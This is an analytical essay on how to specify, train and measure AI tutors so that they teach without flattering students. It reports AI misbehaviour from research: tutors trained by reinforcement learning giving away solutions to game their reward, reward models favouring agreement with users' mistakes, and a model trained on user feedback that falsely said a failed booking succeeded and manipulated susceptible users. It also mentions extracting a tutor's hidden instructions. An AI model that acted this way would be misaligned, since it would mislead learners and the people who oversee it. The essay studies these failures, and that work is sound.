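Enjoyment has a similar problem as a target, because a tutor could raise it with jokes, games and easy questions. Asking students how much they enjoy the subject, rather than the session, reduces this problem, but maximising love of algebra would still be a strange goal. Ines may have good reasons for preferring history. Confusion and effort are also sometimes unpleasant, and some of both probably helps learning.

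Setting a minimum for students' enjoyment of a subject is more sensible than trying to maximize it. Students who use the tutor should enjoy working on the subject without help as much as similar students who don't use it, or at least not much less. Teachers could test this without a questionnaire by offering an optional extra problem at the end of a lesson, although a student might also accept it to please her teacher.

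Students can persist too much as well as too little. Suppose a worksheet has ten problems and four require methods that Ines has never met. If she skips those four and works on the rest, her skip rate is 0.4, but she has used her time well. A tutor trained to reduce skipping might instead encourage her to spend the whole lesson on one problem she can't solve, which would improve her record of persistence but probably teach her less.

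The target should therefore count skips only on problems that students could reasonably be expected to solve. Before a trial, researchers could choose problems that at least half of similar students solve without AI. Some of these would still be too hard for a particular student, so the target skip rate should be low but not zero.

### A specification in full

Grace Liu and colleagues conclude from their persistence experiments that developers should build up people's long-term competence as well as completing the immediate task. One way to make this precise is to treat learning as the goal and the affective side effects as limits:

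**Maximise L(t), subject to P(t) ≥ P(c) − m and −u ≤ B(t) ≤ v**

The symbols have these meanings:

- **t** is the tutor under test, and **c** is the comparison, here the usual lesson.
- **L(t)** is expected unaided learning, meaning the average score that students offered the tutor would get on a later test without AI.
- **P(t)** and **P(c)** are average persistence without AI in the two groups. For each student, persistence is the share of within-reach problems that she does not skip.
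- **m** is the margin, the largest acceptable fall in average persistence.
- **B(t)** is calibration bias, the students' average stated chance of success without AI minus their actual success rate.
- **u** and **v** are the largest acceptable underconfidence and overconfidence. Together they set the band.

Suppose a school chooses a margin of 0.05, allows underconfidence of up to 0.05 and overconfidence of up to 0.10, and tries two tutors. Tutor A gives quick hints that soon turn into full solutions. Tutor B asks students for an attempt first and gives less help as they improve.

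| Measure, without AI | Usual lesson | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, L | 50% | 58% | 55% |
| Persistence, P | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Average stated chance | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Actual success rate | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Bias, B | +0.08 | +0.16 | +0.05 |

The floor for persistence is 0.75, which is 0.05 below the usual lesson's 0.80. Tutor A is below that floor, and its bias of +0.16 is above the limit of +0.10. Tutor B meets both conditions, so the school should choose B, even though A's students scored three points higher. If neither tutor had met both conditions, the school would have kept its usual lesson.

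Someone could reasonably think three points of learning is too much to give up. A softer version of the rule subtracts a penalty from the test score in proportion to the total breach. Tutor A is 0.03 below the persistence floor and 0.06 above the bias limit, a total breach of 0.09. With a penalty of 20 points per unit of breach, A's adjusted score is 58 − 20 × 0.09 = 56.2, which is still higher than B's 55. B wins if the penalty is above about 33 points per unit; at 50, for example, A's score falls to 53.5.

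Both versions require a value judgement. With a penalty, the school has to decide how many marks a given loss of persistence is worth. With fixed limits, it only has to decide how much loss is too much, which teachers can probably discuss more easily. But fixed limits treat a tutor that just misses a limit the same as one that misses it by a lot.

A trial only estimates these averages, so its result also depends on chance. Suppose the school assigned 400 students individually to Tutor B and 400 to the usual lesson, and persistence has a standard deviation of 0.30 among students. The difference of −0.02 then has a standard error of about 0.021 and a 95% range from −0.06 to +0.02, so the true fall could be larger than the margin. With 1,000 students in each group, the range would be about −0.046 to +0.006, which is just within the margin. Medical researchers call checking the range against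 a margin a non-inferiority test. They require evidence that a treatment is not much worse, because a small trial can easily miss a harm.

The band for bias also needs an exception. If students in the usual lesson were overconfident by 0.15 and the tutor's students by 0.12, the tutor would fail even though its students judged themselves more accurately. The school could accept any tutor whose students' bias is inside the band or closer to zero than the comparison group's.

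### Compared with what?

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the margin. Suppose students' average persistence was 0.86 in September. By December it is 0.80 with the usual lesson, 0.78 with Tutor B, and 0.76 among students who got neither a tutor nor a replacement lesson. Tutor B fails if its students are compared with their September average, because they have dropped by 0.08. But they are only 0.02 below the students who had the usual lesson, and 0.02 above those who had neither. Even Tutor A, whose students are at 0.72, would meet the persistence condition if they were compared with the students who had neither.

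AI-safety researchers have encountered this problem in work on side effects. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its objective doesn't account for the vase. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so one proposal is to penalise it for any change to its surroundings. That requires a baseline describing how the surroundings would have been if the robot had not acted.

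Victoria Krakovna and colleagues later showed that using the world's starting state as the baseline gives the robot a reason to stop changes that have nothing to do with it. Comparing students with their own past has the same flaw. Interest in mathematics tends to decline during secondary school, so a tutor judged against the start of the school year would be blamed for the effects of adolescence. It would also get credit when students became more confident simply because they were older.

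If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, a robot penalized for departing from it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, so that the vase breaks anyway. Similarly, if a tutor were penalized for any difference in persistence, one that had made students more persistent could improve its score by discouraging them. The specification above avoids this because it sets a minimum for P but no maximum.

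A tutor is supposed to change students, so a general penalty for change makes no sense. The designer has to name the changes to avoid, and can miss some. For example, the specification would not rule out a tutor that made students lonelier.

For a school deciding what to buy, the usual lesson is the best comparison because the tutor would replace it. But if the school adopts a tutor that lowers persistence by 0.05, lessons with that tutor become next year's comparison, and the next tutor may lower persistence by another 0.05. After four rounds, persistence could have fallen from 0.80 to 0.60 even though each tutor stayed within the allowed drop. Keeping a fixed reference group, or the original floor of 0.75, would prevent this.

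### Averages and the students who lose most

Tutor B's small average loss could hide a large loss among the students who most need help. Suppose the quarter of students with the lowest initial self-efficacy have a persistence of 0.65 in the usual lesson, and the others 0.85. With Tutor B, the first group falls by 0.17 to 0.48, and the others rise to 0.88. The average falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, so the tutor still passes.

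Averaging bias across students can hide it in the same way, because some students' overconfidence cancels out others' underconfidence. Averaging the size of each student's error, ignoring its direction, does not fully solve this, because chance alone produces some error. A student who states a chance of 0.5 on each of ten problems, and really has that chance, will often solve four or six. Her apparent error would average about 0.12 even though her judgement is perfect.

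A better way is to name the groups in advance, for instance by students' self-efficacy at the start, and apply the limits to each group. If a trial with 1,000 students in each arm is split into quarters, each quarter has 250 students per arm, and chance alone could make a quarter look 0.05 worse. Either the margins for groups have to be wider or the trial has to be about four times as large. Testing several groups also makes it more likely that a harmless tutor fails one of the tests by chance.

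Targets can't protect every student, because nobody can observe the same student both with and without the tutor in the same term. Ines may have lost persistence even though her group gained it on average. A school can still let teachers take a student off the tutor when she seems to be doing badly, whatever the averages show.

How to weigh gains for some students against losses for others is also a moral choice, which a larger sample can't settle. A tutor that helps 90 students a good deal and slightly discourages 10 may be worth having, particularly if those 10 can use something else. If they can't, there is a much stronger case for setting a minimum outcome for each group.

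### When the tutor changes what students want

An AI tutor can change what a student wants, but most targets take people's wishes as given and measure whether a system satisfies them. One tutor might leave a student, Ines, fascinated by mathematics, while another might leave her cheerfully indifferent to it. A year later, she might approve of either change, because she would be judging it by the preferences the tutor had given her.

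Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. In 2022 they proposed estimating how a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it, and penalising shifts outside a range considered safe. In simulations, this reduced manipulation while keeping users engaged. But the researchers had specified the simulated users' preferences, and no one has such a specification for real students.

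In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Every definition either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or was too cautious to be useful. For example, a tutor that must follow only Ines's present wishes can never interest her in mathematics, which rules out much of what good teachers do. But if only her later wishes count, the tutor may do anything that leaves her content.

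Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues made a related argument in 2025. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean how well a system behaves within a relationship with its user, where each influences the other and the user's preferences change over time. They draw on self-determination theory, which suggests judging the relationship by whether it supports autonomy, competence and relatedness. They also discuss conflicts within one person, such as between what she wants now and what would be good for her later. Ines has that conflict every evening, when she wants to finish by nine but also wants to pass in June.

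The three needs are a steadier standard than Ines's opinion of algebra, because she presumably needs some competence and autonomy whichever subject she prefers. They still don't determine how much weight to give to June. A modest target would be to prepare her to choose a subject well and leave the choice to her. The tutor would meet it if she knew roughly how good she was, had had some real success on her own, and had heard what the subject leads to, even if she then picked history.

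### What developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026 has five core values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The value closest to this subject is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value concerns the user's state and perhaps her later conduct. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

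The Spec also covers controlling side effects, but this guidance is for AI agents acting on a user's behalf, where the danger is an unwanted change in the world. It doesn't easily apply to a change in a learner. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company also clarified its principles on "appropriate relational interactions for teens" in August 2026. These principles bear on relatedness.

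Study mode, OpenAI's guarded tutor, has more specific instructions. OpenAI says they aim to encourage active participation, manage cognitive load, prompt students to reflect on their own thinking, foster curiosity, and give supportive, practical feedback. Supportive feedback is a tutor behaviour that is supposed to produce curiosity, a state in the student. The programmer Simon Willison asked the tutor for its instructions in several ways and got the same text each time, so he believes it is real. *OpenAI: Introducing study mode* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the text. It forbids the model to solve a mathematics problem in its first reply, which is a very clear behavioural target. At the launch, OpenAI warned that such instructions made the tutor's behaviour inconsistent, and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

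In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues include clauses at all three levels. They discourage flattery and white lies, which are behaviours. They also want people to leave conversations "feeling better off", and they count supporting a person's growth as a sign of real care. They accept reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

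Feeling better off is the weakest of these targets for a tutor because students can feel better without doing better, as with GPT Tutor. Growth is a stronger target, though the constitution doesn't specify how to measure it, which is understandable in a general document for all of Claude's ordinary uses.

Google developed LearnLM, its family of models for teaching, around five principles, which its *Evidence-Based Exemplar* (2025) lists as inspiring active learning, managing cognitive load, deepening metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The principle on curiosity concerns feelings most directly. The wording Liang quotes in *Decoding Google's LearnLM technical paper* gives the reason that curiosity leads to self-efficacy and to lifelong learning, an outcome decades away.

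Google also scores models on these principles, so its targets are the most measurable of the three companies'. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than rival models of the time on all five principles. But educators played the learners in these conversations, and experts judged the results. A high score for stimulating curiosity therefore shows that the tutor behaved as experts think it should, not that students became more curious.

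| Document | Clause about feelings or growth | Level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Strengthen people's ability to act for themselves | State and later outcome |
| OpenAI, study mode | Give supportive feedback | Behaviour |
| OpenAI, study mode | Foster curiosity | State |
| Askell and colleagues | Avoid flattery and white lies | Behaviour |
| Askell and colleagues | Leave people feeling better off | State |
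| Askell and colleagues | Support growth | State and later outcome |
| Google, LearnLM | Stimulate curiosity | State, but scored as behaviour |

These clauses state intentions without setting an amount, a comparison group or a date. The specification above would turn those intentions into tests, and a company could adopt both the clauses and the specification.

### Who sets the target?

Ines, her parents, her teacher and the company may want different things from the same tutor. At ten in the evening she wants the answer. Her parents want better marks, her teacher wants her to manage alone in class, and the company wants her to come back.

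Under OpenAI's Spec, as Newsroom America summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A firm that sells a tutor to schools can therefore prevent it from giving answers, but in ordinary ChatGPT, Ines can switch study mode off. Parents and teachers have no rank of their own, so they depend on the settings a company offers them.

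The Spec also addresses the gap between what people ask for and what they would want after thinking about it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Spec asks the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences, and to raise them where appropriate. But the model must not treat its guess about what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. The chatbot could therefore remind Ines that she has a test on Friday and then, if she still insists, show her the solution. A tired fifteen-year-old with a test on Friday is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

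If Ines decides each time, she may choose help that undermines her own judgement. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI was undermining users' judgement, and found that people tended to rate the conversations with these signs favourably at the time. But if the tutor overrules her, she may feel controlled and open another chatbot. Since the chess players regretted overusing their answer button, one compromise is to let Ines set a limit in advance. A tutor could ask her in September, when nothing is due, how much help she wants on a bad evening, and hold her to it unless she changes the setting the next day.

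Different people could then set different parts of the specification. Ines's teacher is best placed to choose the test that defines learning, and Ines should decide whether she wants to become interested in mathematics. Parents can reasonably insist on a minimum level of persistence, especially for younger children who can't yet judge what they are giving up. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives wider public influence over AI as a reason for publishing the Spec, and a published margin would give parents and teachers something definite to dispute. The company that makes the tutor knows most about it, but also gains from a generous margin. Whoever sets the margin should write it down before seeing the results, because a company that has just measured a loss of 0.07 is likely to choose a limit that allows it, such as 0.08.

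## Can a tutor be trained on these targets without learning to flatter?

A tutor can probably be trained on these targets without learning to flatter if developers don't train it to maximise how students say they feel, but nobody seems to have shown this with real students. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour the developer never considered. Praise is easy to give and pleases most people, so training can easily strengthen it by accident.

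### Ways to train a tutor

The quickest method is to write instructions for the model, as OpenAI did for study mode. A developer can change them in an afternoon, but models follow them inconsistently.

Human ratings can capture qualities that are hard to put into a rule. People compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. Developers then train the tutor to write replies that the reward model scores highly. But raters judge a reply without seeing its effect on a student the following week.

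Automated graders replace the raters with another language model and a written list of criteria. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) scored several possible replies to each student message. Half of the score came from GPT-4o, which checked six criteria, including whether the reply motivated the student to persist. The other half was the predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct. They then trained a small model to produce replies more like the higher-scoring ones.

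The predicted chance that a student would answer the next question correctly was 0.65 with the trained tutor, 0.49 with GPT-4o and 0.45 with human tutors. GPT-4o judged 92% of the trained tutor's replies encouraging, compared with 53% of the human tutors' replies. No real students took part, and the same program predicted student answers in training and in the final test. A tutor can also make a correct answer more likely by asking an easier question, though the criteria were partly meant to discourage this. A reply can meet the encouragement criterion whether or not the student has earned encouragement.

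In reinforcement learning, the tutor holds whole conversations and gets a reward at the end of each, which can be based on what the student can then do. This comes closest to the targets in the previous section. But it takes thousands of conversations, so researchers usually have another language model play the student.

### One method in detail

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor this way on 10,000 mathematics problems. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem again several times. The reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty if automated graders found that the tutor had given away the answer or been unhelpful.

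With no penalty, the student's success rate rose by 36 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. The student could still read the tutor's messages while retrying the problem, so stating the answer was the surest way to earn the first part of the reward. A penalty of 1.5, the largest tried, reduced the share of conversations with a giveaway to 5.4% and the gain in success rate to 21 points.

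Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test to remove this advantage. Their method, EDUARDO, uses 8,671 pairs of similar problems and works as follows:

1. Before any tutoring, the simulated student tries the second problem of a pair 16 times. Suppose it succeeds 8 times, a rate of 0.50.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the first problem for up to 22 turns.
3. The software hides everything the tutor wrote, and the student tries the second problem 16 more times with only its own messages to look at. Suppose it now succeeds 12 times, a rate of 0.75.
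4. An automated grader checks that the tutor said nothing false and didn't hand over the solution. If the tutor fails either check, it gets a penalty instead of a reward.
5. If it passes, the reward is the gain as a share of the largest possible gain, with a discount for long-winded tutoring.

**gain = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)**

In this example, the gain is 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5.

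Training raised the largest tutor's average gain from 0.22 to 0.29. In a separate test, an independent scoring model rated its replies above a human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training.

The most useful result came from removing the checks in step 4. In the smallest tutor, the gain hardly changed (0.23 instead of 0.25), but the share of conversations in which it gave away the solution rose from 31% to 61%. The simulated student did about as well either way, so a reward for the student's learning did not discourage the tutor from giving away solutions.

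Training also changed behaviour that the reward didn't cover. Requests for students to justify their reasoning rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves. The tutor stopped setting independent work, because the benefits appear over several problems and each conversation covered only one. This is a serious loss, since Bandura recommended withdrawing help until people cope alone. Encouraging remarks stayed rare, at about 2%. The tutor had no incentive to flatter students, but the reward also didn't encourage it to notice when one was about to give up.

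Even how often a tutor is found to give away answers depends heavily on the grader. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that one untrained model gave away the answer in 29% of conversations. Macina and colleagues found a rate of 93% for the same model, perhaps because they also counted conversations that left the student only trivial work.

### What happens when confidence is the reward

Suppose a company trains a tutor to raise the chance students give themselves of solving a standard set of equations alone. The invented figures below show four ways the tutor could do this.

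| What the tutor does | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches well | 0.66 | 0.60 | +0.06 |
| Praises every attempt | 0.76 | 0.50 | +0.26 |
| Sets easier practice problems | 0.72 | 0.48 | +0.24 |
| Hides errors | 0.78 | 0.42 | +0.36 |

Hiding errors earns the highest reward and leaves students least able to solve the equations. Good teaching earns the lowest.

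Adding the success rate to the reward still leaves an incentive to flatter. If success and stated confidence count equally, good teaching and constant praise tie at 1.26. If a tutor taught well and also praised every attempt, students might state a chance of 0.80 and succeed at a rate of 0.60, for a total of 1.40. This tutor would beat one that taught equally well but praised honestly, however small the weight on confidence.

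Rewarding accurate confidence avoids this problem. Yuh and Jain (2026) describe a rare example in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, a system they built for people learning to land a simulated drone. Before each attempt, the system chose whether to assist with the controls and whether its feedback would be negative, neutral or positive. One of its three goals was to match learners' confidence to their skill, so giving a badly overconfident novice positive feedback earned the system a smaller reward (0.20) than giving negative feedback (0.60).

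In a study of 40 people, this goal remained the system's top priority for nine. Those nine finished with an average score of 79 out of 100 but an average confidence of only 47. Yuh and Jain reasonably take this gap as a sign that the system had chosen the right goal for them, but it clearly hadn't achieved that goal. Everyone got the personalised system, so the study can't show whether it made anyone's confidence more accurate. The system also had only six combinations of help and tone to choose from, while a chatbot can generate new kinds of flattery.

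### Evidence from training on approval

Companies have a more tempting score than confidence, which is whether users like a reply. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed when training on human preferences makes it worse. In the standard idealised account, training changes the probability of each reply like this:

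**new probability ∝ old probability × e^(strength × reward)**

Suppose a tutor agrees with a student's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing always earns one point more than correcting it. Training at a strength of 1 doubles the rate of agreement to 40%, and training at a strength of 2 raises it to 65%. If corrections earned more, the same training would make the tutor more honest.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30–40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased agreement with the wrong answer on those questions and reduced it on the others. So training on preferences produces flattery often enough to matter, though not always.

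Training on direct feedback from users can have worse effects. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, which resembles a tutor hiding errors. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward this and to behave properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. A tutor could learn to give empty praise only to the students who respond to it, and a check of average conversations might miss this.

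Tutoring tests show that ordinary models are already sycophantic. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that a student mentioning an answer could change the accuracy of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, by up to 15%, raising it if the answer was right and lowering it if it was wrong. The effect tended to be smaller in more capable models.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested two stronger models, which newer ones have since replaced, on common misconceptions in six subjects. After the model's first reply, a scripted student pressured it in one of three ways. The table shows how often the model then endorsed the misconception or was unclear about whether it was wrong.

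| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| "My notes say I'm right" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Advanced jargon used out of place | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The overall rate was 14%, which may be too low. Two automated graders marked each reply, and when Kasneci and Kasneci reread 98 that both graders had marked as not sycophantic, they reclassified 10 as sycophantic. If the same share applied to all such replies, the overall rate would be about 23%. The students were scripted, so neither figure shows how often this happens in real homework sessions. The test also covers only agreement with mistakes, so a tutor could pass it and still overpraise correct work.

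### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to reward the tutor for what students can do later without help. Success during tutoring is a poor substitute. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Fu, Steyvers and Smyth (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI overestimated how well they did once it was removed. If the reward depends on unaided results, praise raises it only when the praise helps students learn.

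This approach takes time and many students. If each student answers one test question and about half get it right, reliably detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two versions of a tutor takes roughly 1,600 students per version. The test must also come late enough for the benefits of independent practice to show, or training will remove that practice, as it did in EDUARDO.

This reward might also improve persistence. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes its system's effect on exam scores mainly to extra time and attempts, though that is only a mediation estimate. But a tutor could also raise test scores with drills that students hate.

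Keeping feelings as a constraint addresses that problem. The tutor that taught well and praised everything would fail the limits in the previous section, because its students would be overconfident by 0.20 when the limit was 0.10. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar rule for agreement, under which training may not make a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the example above, a one-point penalty for agreeing with a mistake would keep the rate of such agreement at 20% but not lower it, so a tutor that started out sycophantic would stay that way.

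A constraint also works only as well as the measure that enforces it. In Kasneci and Kasneci's study, GPT-5.2 detected no sycophancy when it graded its own tutoring, but the final count was 322 cases. Williams and colleagues used automated graders to remove manipulative conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

Developers can also use measures that the tutor can't influence directly. If the tutor asks Ines how confident she is, it can ask just after an easy success. A teacher could instead ask her about a specific equation on paper, or see whether she tries an optional problem. This data takes longer to collect than chat logs, and there is less of it. A tutor can also still affect these measures indirectly, for example by drilling the kind of question the teacher always sets. It is sensible to keep at least one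 measure out of training and use it only to check the result.

### Planning when not to help

A tutor that optimizes only for the current problem will nearly always help, because help nearly always improves the next answer. Suppose Ines has a 0.60 chance of solving an equation alone and a 0.95 chance with a hint. The hint adds 0.35 expected correct answers today. If working alone would raise her chance on each of the next ten problems by 0.05, withholding the hint adds 0.50 expected correct answers later, so the tutor should wait. If working alone would raise her chance by only 0.02, the later gain is 0.20, so the tutor should give the hint.

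*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) works out such a plan for a simulated person making a series of decisions. The person is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The AI's advice is always correct, but each piece of unneeded advice makes the person less likely to follow the next. Over 100 decisions, an AI that planned ahead stayed silent in familiar situations, and the person got 91% right, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none.

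No people took part, and the simulated person never learns anything. The AI holds back so that the person will keep listening, which is nearly the opposite of what a tutor should aim for. A tutor with that goal could succeed even if Ines never stopped depending on it.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which skill grows with practice and decays when people hand work to an AI, and people hand over more when the AI's results look better than their own. In this model, help can improve results at first but leave people worse off in the long run than if they had never had it. A more capable AI can increase this risk, because handing over work looks worthwhile for longer. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) builds the user's own improvement into the assistant's plan, for skills such as performance driving.

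Any such plan depends on a good estimate of how much a student gains by struggling. If the tutor overestimates this gain, the student struggles for little benefit. Both models also leave out emotion, so neither can identify when useful struggle becomes discouraging.

### Are simulated students' emotions realistic enough?

Present evidence does not show that a tutor can be trained on these targets without learning to flatter. A simulated student can make real mistakes, because a small language model fails at some mathematics problems. Macina and colleagues relied on this and gave their simulated student no personality. But a simulated student loses no free time and faces no test, so when it writes that it is frustrated, its words are useful only if they match what real students would say.

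Teachers who have tried simulated students often find them unconvincing. In interviews described in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), teachers found the simulated students' language too complex and their emotional responses lacking. *TutorUp* (2025) used simulated students to train tutors to deal with disengagement, and two participants called them "too smart" and lacking in complexity.

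Simulated patients used to train counsellors have a similar fault. Participants in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) found them realistic in many ways but wanted more resistance and ambivalence, because most of the patients seemed ready to change. The paper links this to the agreeableness that models acquire from human feedback. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) likewise found that a simulated client in distress lacked ambiguity and resistance. An agreeable simulated student would probably report feeling encouraged by almost any kind remark, so a tutor trained on its reports would learn to flatter.

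Better simulators can improve other parts of tutoring. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a chess tutor by scoring the moves a simulated student chose after reading its advice. Competitive players rated this tutor's advice above that of a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student, but nobody measured whether learners felt or played any better. *PEARL* (2026) separates a simulated student's thinking from its decisions, which might make it possible to represent a student who understands a step but lacks the motivation to take it.

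Researchers also lack a good test of whether simulated students react emotionally as real students do. According to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), a common automated check is whether a simulated student stays consistent with its assigned description. The paper also compares simulated replies with what real students wrote. A simulated student could pass both checks and still respond to praise differently from a real one.

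A stricter test would repeat a finished experiment, using simulated students in place of the real ones, and compare the results. In the experiment by Alsaiari and colleagues, for example, warm comments made real students less angry but had no other clear effect on their emotions. If the same comments made simulated students happier, calmer and more confident, developers would know not to train a tutor on the simulated students' feelings.

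## How can the effects be measured once a tutor is in use?

Simulated students are a poor guide to real students' feelings, so developers and schools have to measure real students while they use a tutor. In March 2026, OpenAI published a plan for doing this, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it is still testing.

### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes five parts:

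1. **System instructions** are written directions that fit the model's behaviour to a particular way of teaching. They measure nothing themselves, but they let researchers compare two ways of teaching on the same model.
2. **Learning interaction classifiers** are programs that search chats, with names removed, for "learning moments". They label features of each one, such as engagement and the correction of errors.
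3. **Learning quality graders** score each moment on whether the learner reached her objective and how well the exchange followed good teaching practice.
4. **Longitudinal learning graders** follow the same learner from chat to chat and track her engagement, her persistence and how she plans and checks her work.
5. **Standardised measures** are existing tests and questionnaires from outside the company. Learners take them inside ChatGPT before, during and after their period of access.

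Suppose Ines asks the tutor about 3(x − 2) = 12, gets it wrong twice and then solves it. A classifier would mark the exchange as a learning moment, a quality grader would score it, and a longitudinal grader would compare it with her chats from earlier in the term. Schools can add exam scores, attendance or classroom observations to these measures.

OpenAI lists five capabilities that the suite can track over time. Two of them, task persistence and autonomous motivation, are close to affective side effects. OpenAI defines task persistence as how far a learner "sits with and pushes through cognitive challenges", and autonomous motivation as how far learners are "shaping their own studies" instead of following the model's directions. The other three are productive engagement, metacognition and recall. The list does not include self-efficacy or liking for a subject, but Susanna Loeb, who directs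 the Stanford group working on the suite, hopes the research will cover students' confidence in themselves as learners.

The definition of persistence is sensible, but chats record only the effort students make in them. If Ines closes the laptop and works on paper for twenty minutes, she appears to have given up. She may also keep going when she has the tutor but stop at once without it.

OpenAI's definition of autonomous motivation is odder, because it depends on who directs the interaction. In self-determination theory, the term means acting for reasons one accepts as one's own, such as interest. By OpenAI's definition, Ines is highly autonomous when she tells the chatbot to solve six equations so that she can go to bed, and less so when she happily follows a tutor's plan because she wants to understand algebra.

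### The study mode trial

The suite grew out of an earlier trial of study mode, OpenAI's guarded tutor. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews switched off. The other two groups used two versions of study mode, which OpenAI counterbalanced across the subjects. Sessions were meant to last 40 minutes, but some students used more of that time than others, so OpenAI reports intent-to-treat effects.

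In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the comparison group, so if that group averaged 60 marks, they would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, they also scored higher, but OpenAI could not distinguish the difference from chance. Technical problems had reduced study time in neuroscience, which may explain why the results differed between subjects, but a clear gain in only one of two subjects could also be luck.

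OpenAI asked students about their academic confidence before its trial of study mode, but the only results it has reported are exam scores. The trial therefore provides evidence that study mode helps students revise for at least one exam, but no evidence about how it affects their attitudes or confidence.

### The Estonian study

The main test of the suite is in Estonia, where OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are running a study of students aged 16 to 18. OpenAI announced nearly 20,000 participants, but slides from the national programme, TI-Hüpe (2026), or AI Leap in English, give a figure of more than 9,000 for the research. The programme had invited 19,674 students to use its app, which is close to OpenAI's figure, so the study may be about half the announced size.

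The app is a guarded tutor based on ChatGPT. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a student who asks for an essay on Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for and whether she is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how the tutor should behave, including that it should reassure students that confusion is part of learning. The study is a randomised trial that combines chat logs with standardised tests and tracks changes in motivation, persistence and self-regulation.

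Students got access in late January 2026, and Apolitical expected findings later in the year. OpenAI and its partners do not appear to have published any by early December. TI-Hüpe has scheduled interim results for the 2026/27 school year and full results for 2027/28.

So far there are only figures on use and satisfaction. By May 2026, 12,417 students had opened an account, and 5,705 (29% of those invited) were using the app in a given month. In a survey of 182 students, average satisfaction was 3.07 against a target of 4.2. The main complaints were that the app asks too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT is better. ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* reports that some students try to get round the restrictions. None of this shows whether the app changes how students feel about chemistry or how long they work at it alone.

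### Can a company measure its own product?

In *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a commentator on a Durham University teaching site notes the mixed results of the trial of OpenAI's study mode. The commentator says that if a company has to invent a new measure to show that its product works, people should question both the measure and the reasons for it.

The suspicion is fair, but OpenAI also has a fair point that exam scores can miss a loss of persistence. The suite also relies partly on questionnaires that other people wrote and validated, which are harder to skew in a product's favour than a company's own graders.

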